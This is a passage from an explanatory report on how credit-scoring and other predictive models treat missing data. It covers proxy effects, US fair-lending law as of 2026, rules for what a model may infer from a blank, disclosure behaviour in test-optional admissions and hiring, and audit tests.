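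Blattner and Nelson didn't test for a proxy effect, but some of their results are relevant to it. One of the most influential inputs in their XGBoost models recorded only whether the time since the last charge-off (a debt the lender has written off as a loss) had a missing-value code. For many people the code is presumably a good sign, since someone who has never had a charge-off has no date to report. Models trained separately on each group relied on much the same inputs, including this one, so the missing value doesn't seem to matter only as a sign of group membership. Blattner and Nelson also cite earlier research which found that the inputs of typical scoring models do not serve as proxies for race or ethnicity. But their own machine-learning models could identify minority applicants better than a simple model could, so that finding may not extend to newer methods.

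Something closer to a proxy effect appears in the Federal Reserve Board's 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring. Recent immigrants had somewhat lower scores than their later repayment justified, probably because their short U.S. credit histories resembled those of young borrowers, who default more often.

### How scoring models code absence

Traditional scorecards had a deliberate rule for blanks. A scorecard divides each field into ranges and gives points for each. *A Quadratic Programming Solution to the FICO Credit Scoring Problem* (Hoadley, 2000) describes the method used at Fair Isaac, now FICO. Each field also has a "no information" category, whose points the developer sets at zero. Because the points in each field average zero, a blank counts as an average answer.

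Hoadley's worked example is a fraud score with 25 fields and 171 categories. The algorithm chooses the points for actual values, within limits, but it can't learn from the outcomes of people who have a blank in the field. This prevents it from learning an effect for missing data in that field, but it also means ignoring any real risk signal in the blank. Treating a blank as an average answer can be unfair, because someone with an excellent but unreported history still loses the points that history would have earned.

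Later models often use the fact that a value is missing as a predictor. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) adds a missingness indicator for most incomplete fields but drops loans that lack a credit score or another key value, on the grounds that those gaps are probably reporting errors.

FICO's public home-equity dataset shows how much depends on the coding. It contains 10,459 applications for credit lines secured on a home, with 23 fields, and marks absence with negative numbers. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) worked out what they probably mean, partly by comparing repayment rates:

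| Code | Where it occurs | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | Every field of 588 applications | No credit record |
| −8 | Various fields | No usable accounts or enquiries |
| −7 | Months since the last late payment | No late payment in the past seven years |
| −7 | Months since the last enquiry, not counting the past week | A lender enquired within the past week |

The code −7 is therefore a good sign in one field and usually a bad sign in the other, since recent enquiries tend to mean that someone is looking for credit. *TIP* (2017) instead interprets −7 as no late payments or no enquiries, which reverses its meaning in the second field. Researchers who use the same data can disagree about what a blank means.

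The papers also treat the codes differently. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* replaces −7 with 84 months in the first field and 0 in the second. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) adds eleven indicators. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses −7 and −8 as ordinary numbers in its decision trees.

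Treating the codes as ordinary numbers can cause serious errors. In a tutorial for the software toolkit AI Explainability 360, one sample applicant has never been late on any account, so the field for months since the last late payment holds the code −7. According to FICO's notes on the data, risk should fall as this number rises. Lenders often constrain models to follow such rules so that the scores make sense to customers. But because −7 is less than 0, a model that followed this rule would have to rate the applicant who has never been late as at least as risky as someone who was late this month.

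The dataset can't show whether any of these codes is a proxy, because it doesn't record applicants' race, sex or age. Most of these studies also delete the 588 applications from people with no credit record, the group the CFPB counts as credit invisible.

### Filling files with other data

If the problem is a lack of information, lenders could also use records of rent, utility or phone payments, or bank account data. FICO argues that machine learning cannot make up for data that do not exist, and offers scores that include telecom payments. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but Blattner and Nelson's experiments with better models support its claim about machine learning.

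Whether rent records help people without a credit file depends on how lenders treated them before. In an invented example, 100 people have no file, and 10 of them would default. Rent records show that 60 always paid on time, and 4% of these would default. The other 40 missed payments, and 19% of them would default. A lender that accepts default risks of up to 8% would have refused all 100, but now accepts the 60 who paid on time. A lender that accepts risks of up to 12% would have accepted all 100, but now refuses the 40 who missed payments. Since many lenders refuse people without a score, new data will more often get people accepted than refused, but some will lose credit they would otherwise have received.

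Industry studies of rent and energy bills that Brevoort and colleagues cite looked at "positive" reporting, which includes only on-time payments. This may not avoid the harm, because the 40 people with missed payments would still have a blank. A lender that retrained its model would find that blanks now meant a 19% risk instead of 10%. A tenant who always paid, but whose landlord doesn't report, would have the same blank and get the same prediction.

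Those figures are invented, but Blattner and Nelson also studied real credit files. They found that adding data on payday loans from an alternative credit agency did not narrow the difference in precision between groups. Earlier research they cite suggests that this is because people who use payday loans are often already behind on their ordinary debts, so the added data largely repeat what their credit files already show.

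Their simulations also show that mortgage lenders' other information, such as home equity, already reduces the share of refusals that are mistaken. Without it, that share would rise from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. More precise scores cut the share to 6.0% for minority applicants, but for low-income applicants it rose to 8.6%, while mistaken approvals fell. With better information, a group can therefore lose some of the approvals it had received because scores were imprecise.

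### Two gaps that stood in for sex

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which at first banned discrimination only by sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. The regulation covers two kinds of missing information in 12 CFR 1002.6.

The first is a telephone listing. Lenders once checked whether an applicant was in the phone book, because people with a fixed home and phone were easier to reach and seemed more reliable. But a household usually had one listing, in the husband's name, so a married woman looked as if she had no phone. Regulation B forbids a lender to consider whether there is a listing in the applicant's name, which can indicate sex, but allows it to consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone, which might indicate risk.

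The second is credit history. Lenders used to report a couple's accounts in the husband's name alone, so a woman who divorced or lost her husband could have no file after decades of paying bills. The regulation requires a lender that considers credit history to include accounts that both spouses may use or are liable for. The lender must also consider an account in the name of a spouse or former spouse if the applicant asks and can show that the account reflects her own creditworthiness. A related rule, section 1002.10, requires lenders to report shared accounts so that each spouse has a history.

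The first rule requires lenders to disregard missing credit information, while the second helps to fill it in. Filling it in is better for an applicant with a good record, but it works only if that record exists somewhere.

Age is a protected trait, but a lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. A thin file that stands in for youth is therefore much less of a legal problem than one that stands in for national origin.

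### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Most gaps have no rule of their own, so general discrimination law has to deal with them. It distinguishes two kinds of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. The law bans it even when the lender isn't hostile to the group, and the ban covers deliberately using a substitute for the trait. A group-blind model that learns to penalise a blank field usually falls outside this definition, since nobody chose the blank for its link with a group. It would be different if a developer kept an indicator for the blank because it tracked race. The hard case is a lender that keeps using a blank after its own audit shows that the blank predicts default only through group membership. A court might decide either way, because the lender knew about the effect but may not have wanted it.

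A lender can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes disparate impact as liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. A claim traditionally has three steps. The applicants first show that a practice harms a group disproportionately. The lender then shows a business need for the practice. The applicants can still win if a less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

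This test applies well to a learned gap effect. In the loan example, learning from the blank raised group B's rejection rate from 25% to 75%, which would easily satisfy the first step. The lender could reply that the blank makes its predictions more accurate, which would be true even though the blank indicated only the applicant's group. The case would then depend on the alternatives, and an obvious one is to ask the applicant for the missing figure. The lender's defence would be much stronger if the blank also predicted default within each group.

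The ban on disparate treatment also limits the remedies. Jeong and colleagues suggest filling in each group's missing values with that group's own average. To do this, a lender would have to use the protected trait in its decisions, which Blattner and Nelson note the Act forbids in credit scoring.

### The law at the end of 2026

Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. Since 1977 it had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to abandon the concept, and the CFPB proposed to remove it from the regulation in November 2025. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It published the rule on 22 April 2026, with effect from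 21 July.

The bureau argues that the Act lacks the wording that creates disparate-impact liability in some other discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It keeps the provisions on telephone listings and spouses' histories. Under the text the bureau proposed, neutral criteria that act as proxies remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. A proxy that a model learned from missing data without the lender intending it would not meet that condition.

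Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts need not accept the bureau's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. Rouzer's account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

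Other laws still allow claims based on effects. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, permits disparate-impact claims. States can go further. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations about its lending model. Among other things, the state's attorney general alleged that the model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college.

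New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. This objection is weaker for missing data than for most inputs, because although a lender needs data on race to discover that a missing value is a proxy for it, the lender can then drop the missing-value indicator or ask for the value without considering any applicant's race.

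The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent them. Developers must also identify gaps and shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and the data must be as complete as possible for the system's purpose. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

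The EU AI Act does not say whether a model may count missing data against an applicant. A lender could comply by collecting more data, by dropping the missing-data indicator or by showing that the effect isn't discriminatory. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

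### Reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to describe the factors the lender actually considered, so "your score was too low" isn't enough. Several reasons on the regulation's sample form amount to missing information, including "no credit file", "limited credit experience" and "credit application incomplete".

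These reasons work well when a lender has an explicit rule about blanks, but they are harder to give when a model has learned the effect of blanks from data. Software that explains a prediction usually reports how much each field contributed, so a blank debt field may appear simply as "debt". Telling the applicant that their debts are too high would then be false, because the lender doesn't know what they are. In FICO's data, someone coded −7 for months since the last late payment has never paid late, but could be told that they did so recently. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* covers the reasons behind refusals, but it did not test whether handling missing values differently would change them.

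An accurate reason for the refusal would be "debt not stated". Applicants could learn from it what they can do about the refusal, but not that leaving the field blank counted against them because of who else tends to do so. Regulation B also lets a lender avoid guessing about an incomplete application by writing to the applicant, saying what is missing and allowing a reasonable time to supply it before making a decision.

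## Deciding what a model may infer from a gap

A lender can ask applicants for a missing debt figure, but some won't reply, and it still has to score them. Somebody should then decide what the model may infer from the blank. Otherwise, training will give the blank whatever effect on the score makes predictions most accurate.

At least four rules are defensible. The table shows the default rate each rule predicts for someone who leaves the debt field blank in two versions of the loan example, one where blanks fall at random within each group and one where people with high debt leave the field blank more often.

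| Rule | What the model may use | Random blanks | Debt-related blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | Everything the gap helps to predict | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| Consent rule | Nothing about the gap | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Within-group rule | What the gap predicts among people of the same group | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Causal rule | What the gap predicts through permitted causes | 8.8% | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Three of the rules agree when a missing value predicts only group membership, but they disagree when it also predicts risk, as many missing values in real data do.

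### Using every gap that predicts

The accuracy rule predicts

E[Y | W, R = 1]

which is the average outcome among people with the same recorded fields W and the same gap. Ordinary training aims for this number.

Its main merit is that the prediction is right on average for people with a blank. In the random version, the lender should expect 18.4 defaults among the 180 such applicants, but predicting a default rate of 8.8% would lead it to expect only 15.8. In the debt-related version the true figure is 26.4, so the shortfall grows to more than ten defaults. Someone has to pay for the unexpected defaults, probably the other borrowers through higher interest rates.

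The argument for using missing data is stronger in medicine. When a doctor decides against a test, the blank reflects the judgement of someone who has seen the patient. In the Boston study by Agniel and colleagues, the timing of test orders often predicted survival better than the results did. Patients also usually haven't withheld anything, so ignoring the blank would not be a way of respecting their choice.

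However, the accuracy rule can penalise a blank merely because one group leaves more blanks, and it goes wrong when the reasons for gaps change.

### Ignoring the gap

*I Prefer not to Say*, by Tobias Leemann and colleagues, develops the consent rule for optional fields. Their main example is a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more, so the insurer could infer from a refusal that a customer is less fit and charge her more, even though she had chosen not to share information about her health. The researchers add that many countries forbid insurers to raise the basic premium of customers who don't share such data.

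Their restriction on inference from availability has two parts. First, the prediction for someone who withholds the optional field must depend only on the other fields. A developer could meet this requirement and still arrive at 10.2% in the loan example by training a separate model, with only the other fields as inputs, on the people who withheld the field. Second, the researchers therefore forbid the model to be more accurate for these people than the best model that uses only the other fields and is trained on everyone. A more accurate model would have to be using something it had learned about people who withhold the field.

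Their Theorem 1 gives the most accurate model that obeys both parts:

- for a blank, E[Y | W]
- for a recorded value x, E[Y | W, R = 0, X = x]

For people whose optional field is blank, the best prediction the restriction permits is E[Y | W]. In the loan example there are no other fields, so this is the overall default rate of 8.8%. The restriction doesn't affect predictions for everyone else, so the model can use their values in full. The model is therefore never less accurate on average than one that drops the optional field.

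For every training record with a value in the optional field, the developer adds a copy with the same outcome and the value deleted. The lender has 820 applicants with a recorded debt, so it adds 820 blank copies to the rows of the 180 applicants who left the field blank. The 1,000 blank rows now contain the outcomes of all 1,000 applicants, and their default rate is 8.8%. The 820 original rows stay the same, so predictions for recorded debts don't change.

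A record with k optional fields filled in needs 2^k versions, one for each combination of deletions. In the researchers' tests with five optional fields, this made the datasets nearly eight times as large. The alternative is to draw records at random, with probability proportional to 2^k, and delete each optional value with probability one half. This keeps the dataset at its original size, but the results were less reliable.

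If a model must give people with and without a blank the same average prediction when their other fields match, a blank looks better the more that risky applicants withhold information. Applicants with a recorded debt default at a rate of 8.5% in the random version and 7.5% in the debt-related one, so a model that predicts accurately for them must also predict an average of 8.5% or 7.5% for applicants with a blank. Leemann and colleagues prove that a model that meets this requirement can be less accurate than one without the optional field.

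They also compared an ordinary, unrestricted model that used the optional field with one that left it out, on eight datasets, looking only at cases where the field was blank. In a dataset on incomes, the ordinary model's predictions were 18.8% lower. The rate of favourable predictions fell from 51.2% to 32.9% for criminal defendants, and from 60.3% to 45.2% in a diabetes dataset. The other five changes were between 2.4 and 5.6, in percent or percentage points. The copying method reduced nearly all of these differences to about 1 or less.

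The researchers summarise this as predictions almost 20% worse than people's other data justified. But in six datasets, including the three with large effects, they had created the blanks themselves and made them depend on the hidden value. The only two datasets with real gaps describe a water treatment plant and horses with colic, and they showed changes of 2.6 and 5.2 points. The experiment proves that a model can penalise missing data heavily, but not how often this happens to real people. The ordinary models also had lower errors on the cases with blanks, so their harsher predictions were on average closer to the truth. The word "justified" therefore assumes that a company may not use this extra accuracy, which is the point in dispute.

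The loss in accuracy from the consent rule can be small. In the defendant data, which had five optional fields, the error rate was 40.8% without those fields, 37.2% under the consent rule and 36.9% with no restriction.

The consent rule doesn't remove group signals from the other fields. Suppose the lender also has a postcode, which predicts default only because it is related to group. In a postcode where half the applicants belong to group B, E[Y | W] is 10% rather than 8.8%. An applicant there who declines to state her debt gets a prediction that depends on which groups her neighbours belong to.

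### Keeping what the gap predicts within groups

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove proxy effects without throwing out every input that is associated with a protected trait. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply it to models that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. The method has two steps:

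1. Train the model with the protected trait as an input, so that no other input has to stand in for it.
2. When making predictions, keep the weights from training but enter the population average of the trait for everyone.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate the proxy effect with 100 invented defendants, half of them Black and half white. Eight in ten Black defendants and three in ten white defendants have a criminal record. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk in a model without race, but only 54.1 points in a model that includes it. The difference, 16.7 points after rounding, is the proxy effect. The average predicted risk is 67% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants with the proxy effect, and 64% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants without it.

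Applied to a gap, the general form of the rule is

Σ P(S = s) × E[Y | W, S = s, R = 1]

The developer calculates the predicted rate for people with a blank in each group, then averages those rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population rather than its share of the blanks. If the blanks are random, this gives 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 12%, or 8.8%, the same as ignoring the blank.

With debt-related blanks, the rule gives 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 15.2%, or 14.2%. It removes only the 0.4 points that come from group B's larger share of the blanks and keeps the rest, because people with a blank default more often in both groups. It also differs from the consent rule in the postcode case, where it still predicts 8.8% for a random blank because the postcode adds no information once group is held fixed.

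Developers could easily get this wrong in a linear model. Yang and Dobbie's formula gives group membership a single weight for all applicants, but in the random version of the loan example, group matters only when debt is unknown. Ordinary least squares therefore gives group B a weight of 1.4 points, although the true difference among applicants with unknown debt is 4. The final prediction for those applicants is 9.7%, which removes only about a third of the proxy effect. To reach 8.8%, the developer has to let the effect of group differ between applicants with known and unknown debt.

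Yang and Dobbie also offer a variant that trains only on white defendants and applies the resulting model to everyone. They reason that arrest records of minority defendants may partly reflect biased policing. This variant looks risky for missing data, because the usual reason for a blank may differ between groups.

Both versions raise a legal difficulty because they use the protected trait in training. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables as one remedy lawmakers could require, but they describe the procedure as explicit discrimination by group to spare people the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that two people who differ only in race get the same prediction. Their argument concerns constitutional limits on government, so it wouldn't by itself exempt a private lender from the ban on using the trait in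 credit scoring.

The rule also leaves average differences between groups in place. If a blank predicts default in both groups and blanks are more common in group B, a larger share of group B still gets the higher prediction. Yang and Dobbie accept this result as proper once proxy effects are gone, but they know of no systematic correction for inputs that measure one group less accurately than another. A field that one group has less chance to fill in is one such input.

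### Deciding by the cause of the gap

Suppose some applicants leave out their debts because the debts are large, while others work shifts and can't get to the bank for the paperwork. If both kinds default more often than average, the within-group rule penalises both. The causal rule tries to separate them. It permits an inference along the path

gap ← debt → default

and forbids one along the path

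gap ← group → debt → default

When a value is missing, the model then predicts E[Y | W, R* = 1], where R* indicates whether the value would be missing if only permitted causes could make it missing.

In the random version of the loan example, only group affects who leaves a blank. Without that influence, blanks occur by chance and the predicted default rate is 8.8%. In the debt-related version, debt and group both affect who leaves a blank, and group's influence can be removed in more than one way. If everyone left blanks at group A's rates (5% with low debt and 25% with high debt), 14.9% of people with a blank would default. At group B's rates (30% and 70%), 12.0% would, because a blank is weaker evidence of high debt when many people with low debt also leave one. The causal graph doesn't determine which group's rates to treat as normal, so the lender has to choose.

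It would also have to know a great deal:

- why the gaps arose, or at least how much each cause contributed in each group
- the true values behind a sample of the blanks, since nobody can calculate rates like 5% and 25% from the recorded debts alone
- whether past decisions relied on facts that nobody recorded, the problem that Goel and colleagues identified for whole missing records

Even with full knowledge of the causes, people would still disagree about some causal paths. Poverty, for example, causes both missed appointments and heart disease. Some people will call that link a risk and others will call it a barrier to care, and no dataset can settle who is right. Leemann and colleagues think causal approaches might be preferable in principle, but object that these require information about how the data arose. They also cite work showing that causal definitions of fairness can backfire,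 for instance by reducing diversity.

A modest version is still feasible. An institution can record the reason for each gap, as the English emergency departments partly do for ethnicity, and set a rule for each reason. A lender could count "no late payment to report" in an applicant's favour and ignore "we did not ask".

The causal rule has a problem in medicine that mostly doesn't arise in lending. In the earlier example, 15% of the 500 patients without a cholesterol result have a heart attack. Suppose doctors saw no need to test 300 of them, whose risk is 5%, and the other 200, whose risk is 30%, could not get an appointment. A rule that ignores gaps caused by poor access is meant to protect those 200 patients, but it would give them the overall average of 10%, a third of their true risk. Excluding such gaps makes sense when a high score counts against a person, but the case for it is much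 weaker when a high score brings help, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the prediction is for.

### Why silence counts as bad news

We have assumed so far that the same people leave the field blank under every rule, but people who choose what to disclose may disclose more or less depending on the rule.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1981. Suppose every applicant in the loan example knows her debt, can prove it, and understands how the lender reasons. If everyone stayed silent, everyone would score 8.8%, so people with low debt would show their figures to get 4%. Only the 300 with high debt would still leave the field blank, and the lender would score a blank at 20%. With many levels of debt, this happens in stages. The applicants with the least debt among those still silent always gain by disclosing it, which raises the average risk of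 the rest, until only those with the most debt have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling is incomplete if some people can't answer. Suppose the 180 applicants whose blanks were random, 110 of them with low debt, still can't answer, and the rest disclose only when it helps them. The blanks then include all 300 people with high debt and the 110 with low debt, and their combined default rate is 15.7%. Scoring every blank at that rate lowers the predicted risk for applicants with high debt from 20%, but raises it for the 110 from their true risk of 4%. Group B is again over-represented among those 110.

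The within-group rule does not help here. It would predict 16.0%, because a blank now indicates high debt in both groups. The consent rule protects the 110 by holding their prediction at 8.8%, but it does the same for everyone who hides a high debt. A lender with a 10% cut-off would approve all 1,000 applicants and should expect 88 defaults, compared with 28 if it knew every debt.

Leemann and colleagues also considered people who share information only when it improves their prediction. They prove (Theorem 2) that if the lender must use E[Y | W] for blanks, no other model is more accurate. This offers limited reassurance, because the requirement already fixes the prediction for everyone who withholds. When they simulated this behaviour on the defendant data, the error rate was 42.9% without the optional field, 40.9% under the consent rule and 36.7% for a model allowed to use the blank as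 evidence.

### What test-optional admissions show

American colleges have run something close to a large trial of the consent rule. In the 2021–22 admissions season, 95% of colleges on the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require a standardised test score, and many promised not to penalise applicants for a missing one.

Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, model a college that announces in advance which score it will assume for applicants who don't send one. Under one reading of the usual promise, which they call "no adverse inference", the college assumes the score it would expect from the rest of the application and ignores the applicant's choice to withhold the real one. This applies the consent rule to an input instead of the outcome. Students submit a score only if it beats the assumed one, and disclosure doesn't unravel, because the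 college has committed to ignoring what Grossman and Milgrom's decision makers would infer from a withheld score.

In the model, this promise helps students with strong applications and low scores. It hurts students who are middling on both and doesn't affect the rest. The college can end up worse off than if it required scores.

If a college may assume any score it likes for applicants who don't submit one, making scores optional can't leave it worse off, but it can hurt applicants. Dessein and colleagues imagine a college that wants students from New Jersey only if they score above 55, while the public would admit them above 25. When everyone's score is visible, the college settles on a cut-off of, say, 40 to limit criticism. If scores are optional, it can assume a score between 40 and 55 for New Jersey applicants who send none, and then reject them all. Nobody can then see which of them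 the public would have admitted. The value an institution fills in for a missing score is a policy choice, so a regulator has good reason to ask who made it.

Real applicants partly believed the promises. In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) studied 275,920 applicants to 50 selective colleges and could see the scores that applicants had withheld. Students tended to hide low scores and send high ones. They judged "low" against their own school grades and against the college, so the same student might send a score to one college and hide it from another. They were also more likely to withhold low scores where the pandemic had closed more local test centres, which fits the theory, since a missing score there could just mean a cancelled test. Disclosure varied with the wording of each college's policy. Differences by race and social background were modest,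 so a missing score was probably a weak sign of group membership in this sample.

Withholding a test score was a strong sign of a low one. According to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, enrolled students in this study who had withheld their scores averaged only the 19th percentile of earlier classes at their colleges. A model trained for accuracy would learn to penalize a missing score heavily, while human readers seem to penalize it less. Conlin and Dickert-Conlin (2017), in *Inference by college admission departments*, estimated that two test-optional colleges underestimated how closely withholding a score was related to having a low one.

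Ignoring a gap can still hurt someone whose missing value would have helped. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) examines applications to Dartmouth College, where 46% of applicants withheld their scores. The researchers could see some of the withheld scores, which the admissions office had not used. Among less advantaged applicants with high scores, the college admitted 10.2% of those who reported them and 2.9% of those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but that is unlikely to fully explain why one was admitted at about 3.6 times the rate of the other.

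These applicants had misjudged how the college would read their scores. Dartmouth considers scores in context, so a 1400 out of 1600 is impressive from a school where few students exceed 1200. Yet only about 40% of applicants with a 1400 submitted it, whatever their background. An option to withhold information does little for people who can't tell whether it would count for or against them. But in a model by Chen and Jin, applicants' mistakes can make the student body more diverse, because some students with better credentials on paper underestimate the penalty for withholding information and so free places for others. A policy that looks fair because of such mistakes may stop working once applicants understand it.

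A statistical model has one advantage here over an admissions officer, who has still noticed a blank even after promising to disregard it. A developer who adds copies to the training data removes the association before the model learns anything.

### Hiding the field or hiding the gap

Another approach is to stop asking for the information, as "ban the box" laws do by forbidding employers to ask about criminal records on job applications. The field is then missing for everyone, so its absence can't count against anyone in particular. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question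 was removed and 43% more afterward.

Agan and Starr's preferred explanation is that employers guessed the missing answer about criminal records from applicants' race, and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates. In effect, employers filled the gap with a separate value for each racial group. The answer had mattered to them, since employers that asked were 63% more likely to call applicants without a record than applicants with one.

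It is less clear whether this changed how many people found work. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link in any racial group between the laws and the employment of men with little education. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrects the data behind an earlier finding that the laws reduced minority men's employment, and finds that the effect persists in one national survey but not in a larger one. Neither study contradicts the callback experiment, which measured an earlier stage of hiring.

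The experiment suggests that deleting a field to avoid problems with its gaps could move the proxy effect to an input where nobody is checking for it. A group-blind model can't use race itself, but it can shift weight to a postcode or a name, as the consent rule does in the postcode example.

An institution can also ask for work history in a form that doesn't reveal gaps. Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, sent 9,022 CVs from fictitious mothers to British employers. Some CVs showed no employment gap, some showed no work for the last two and a half years, and some showed the same gap with a sentence saying that the applicant had left to look after her children. Explaining the gap made no difference to callbacks. A fourth version listed the number of years in each job instead of the dates, and its callback rate was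 4.9 percentage points higher than with the unexplained gap, 5.0 points higher than with the explained gap and 2.9 points higher than with no gap.

The redesigned CV did better than even the one without a gap, so hiding the gap can't fully explain its success. In a follow-up online experiment, people who read a CV that gave experience in years remembered 9.4 years on average, and those who read one with dates remembered 8.4. The true figure was 10. The Behavioural Insights Team's (2021) own report on the trial adds that callbacks for CVs with and without gaps did not differ significantly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a penalty for gaps, but good evidence that employers respond when a CV directly shows what they want to know. A developer who needs to know an applicant's experience could ask for total years in work, so that the model never receives the dates that reveal a career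 break.

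## Auditing a model for the use of gaps

A lender may decide that a blank debt field should not count against anyone, but its model may still have learned to penalise the blank. An auditor can check this with five tests. In each, the auditor should handle gaps exactly as the model will in use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, 2025) simulated 600 combinations of gap rates, causes of gaps and types of data. They found that if a medical model accepts incomplete records in use, testing it with a different method of filling gaps from the one used in practice usually gives a biased estimate of how well it will perform.

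### Test 1: count the gaps

The auditor needs the mask and each person's group to calculate the gap rate for every field in each group. In the loan example, the gap rate is 10% for group A and 50% for group B.

Breaking down the rates of missing data by date and place also helps. Kher, Lee and Hardin (2025) propose this in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data* for 88 sets of US police records, using measures such as the share of blanks in each field on each day. A sudden jump in that share suggests a new form or policy.

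This test covers one field at a time, so it misses patterns that involve several fields. It also counts only values coded as missing, so the auditor should look for fields with suspiciously many zeros, some of which may stand for missing values. Unequal gap rates don't show that the model uses the gaps.

### Test 2: predict the group from the mask

The auditor trains a model to predict each person's group from the missingness mask alone and measures its AUC on held-out records. The auditor then repeats this many times, reshuffling the group labels each time, to see what AUC chance alone would produce.

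The debt field's mask gives an AUC of 0.70. If the labels of the 1,000 applicants were shuffled repeatedly, about 95% of the resulting AUCs would fall between 0.47 and 0.53, so 0.70 is clearly not due to chance. Using only one field leaves little room for overfitting, but a model using hundreds of fields could get a high AUC on its training records by chance.

The AUC is 0.70 whether group B's blanks are random or related to debt, because the gap rates are the same in both versions. A high AUC therefore shows that the mask could act as a proxy, but not that the model uses it as one. A low AUC is evidence against a proxy only for the kind of model the auditor tried.

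### Test 3: train with and without the mask

The auditor trains three models to predict the outcome: one on the values, one on the mask and one on both. The auditor then compares their accuracy overall and within each group. The comparison within groups is needed because a small group hardly affects overall accuracy.

In the loan example, the mask alone predicts default with an AUC of 0.52 if blanks are random and 0.57 if they are related to debt. It predicts group membership much better than it predicts default.

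Building a model that uses only the values is difficult, because a decision tree can identify which values were missing when the gaps are filled with an average. Drawing each missing value at random from the recorded ones prevents this for a single field, but with several fields, an unusual combination of values may still reveal which ones were filled in.

If the mask improves accuracy, the auditor still doesn't know why. The gain could come from a group signal or a risk signal, or merely from the model's ability to tell estimated values from recorded ones. The test also requires retraining the model, which a lender may not let an outside auditor do.

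### Test 4: blank a known field

For this test, the auditor takes people whose debt is on file, deletes the value, reruns the model and records how much each score changes. The average change in each group can mislead on its own, because deleting a value also removes information. So the auditor also needs a comparison model that never had the debt field and was trained on all applicants.

For the 820 applicants with a recorded debt, the average predicted default rates (%) are:

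| | Random blanks: A | Random blanks: B | Debt-related blanks: A | Debt-related blanks: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt on file | 8.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Debt deleted | 10.2 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Model that never had the field | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Change due to lost information | +0.8 | −3.2 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Penalty for the blank | +1.4 | +1.4 | +5.9 | +5.9 |

In the random version, deleting the debt raises group A's average score by 2.2 points and lowers group B's by 1.8. The comparison model shows that the blank itself adds 1.4 points in both groups, and that group B's scores fall only because the lender can no longer see its higher debts. Without that comparison, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model's treatment of blanks favours group B.

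The penalty is the same for everyone with a blank, but group B has more blanks. Averaged over all applicants in each group, it comes to 0.1 points in group A and 0.7 in group B.

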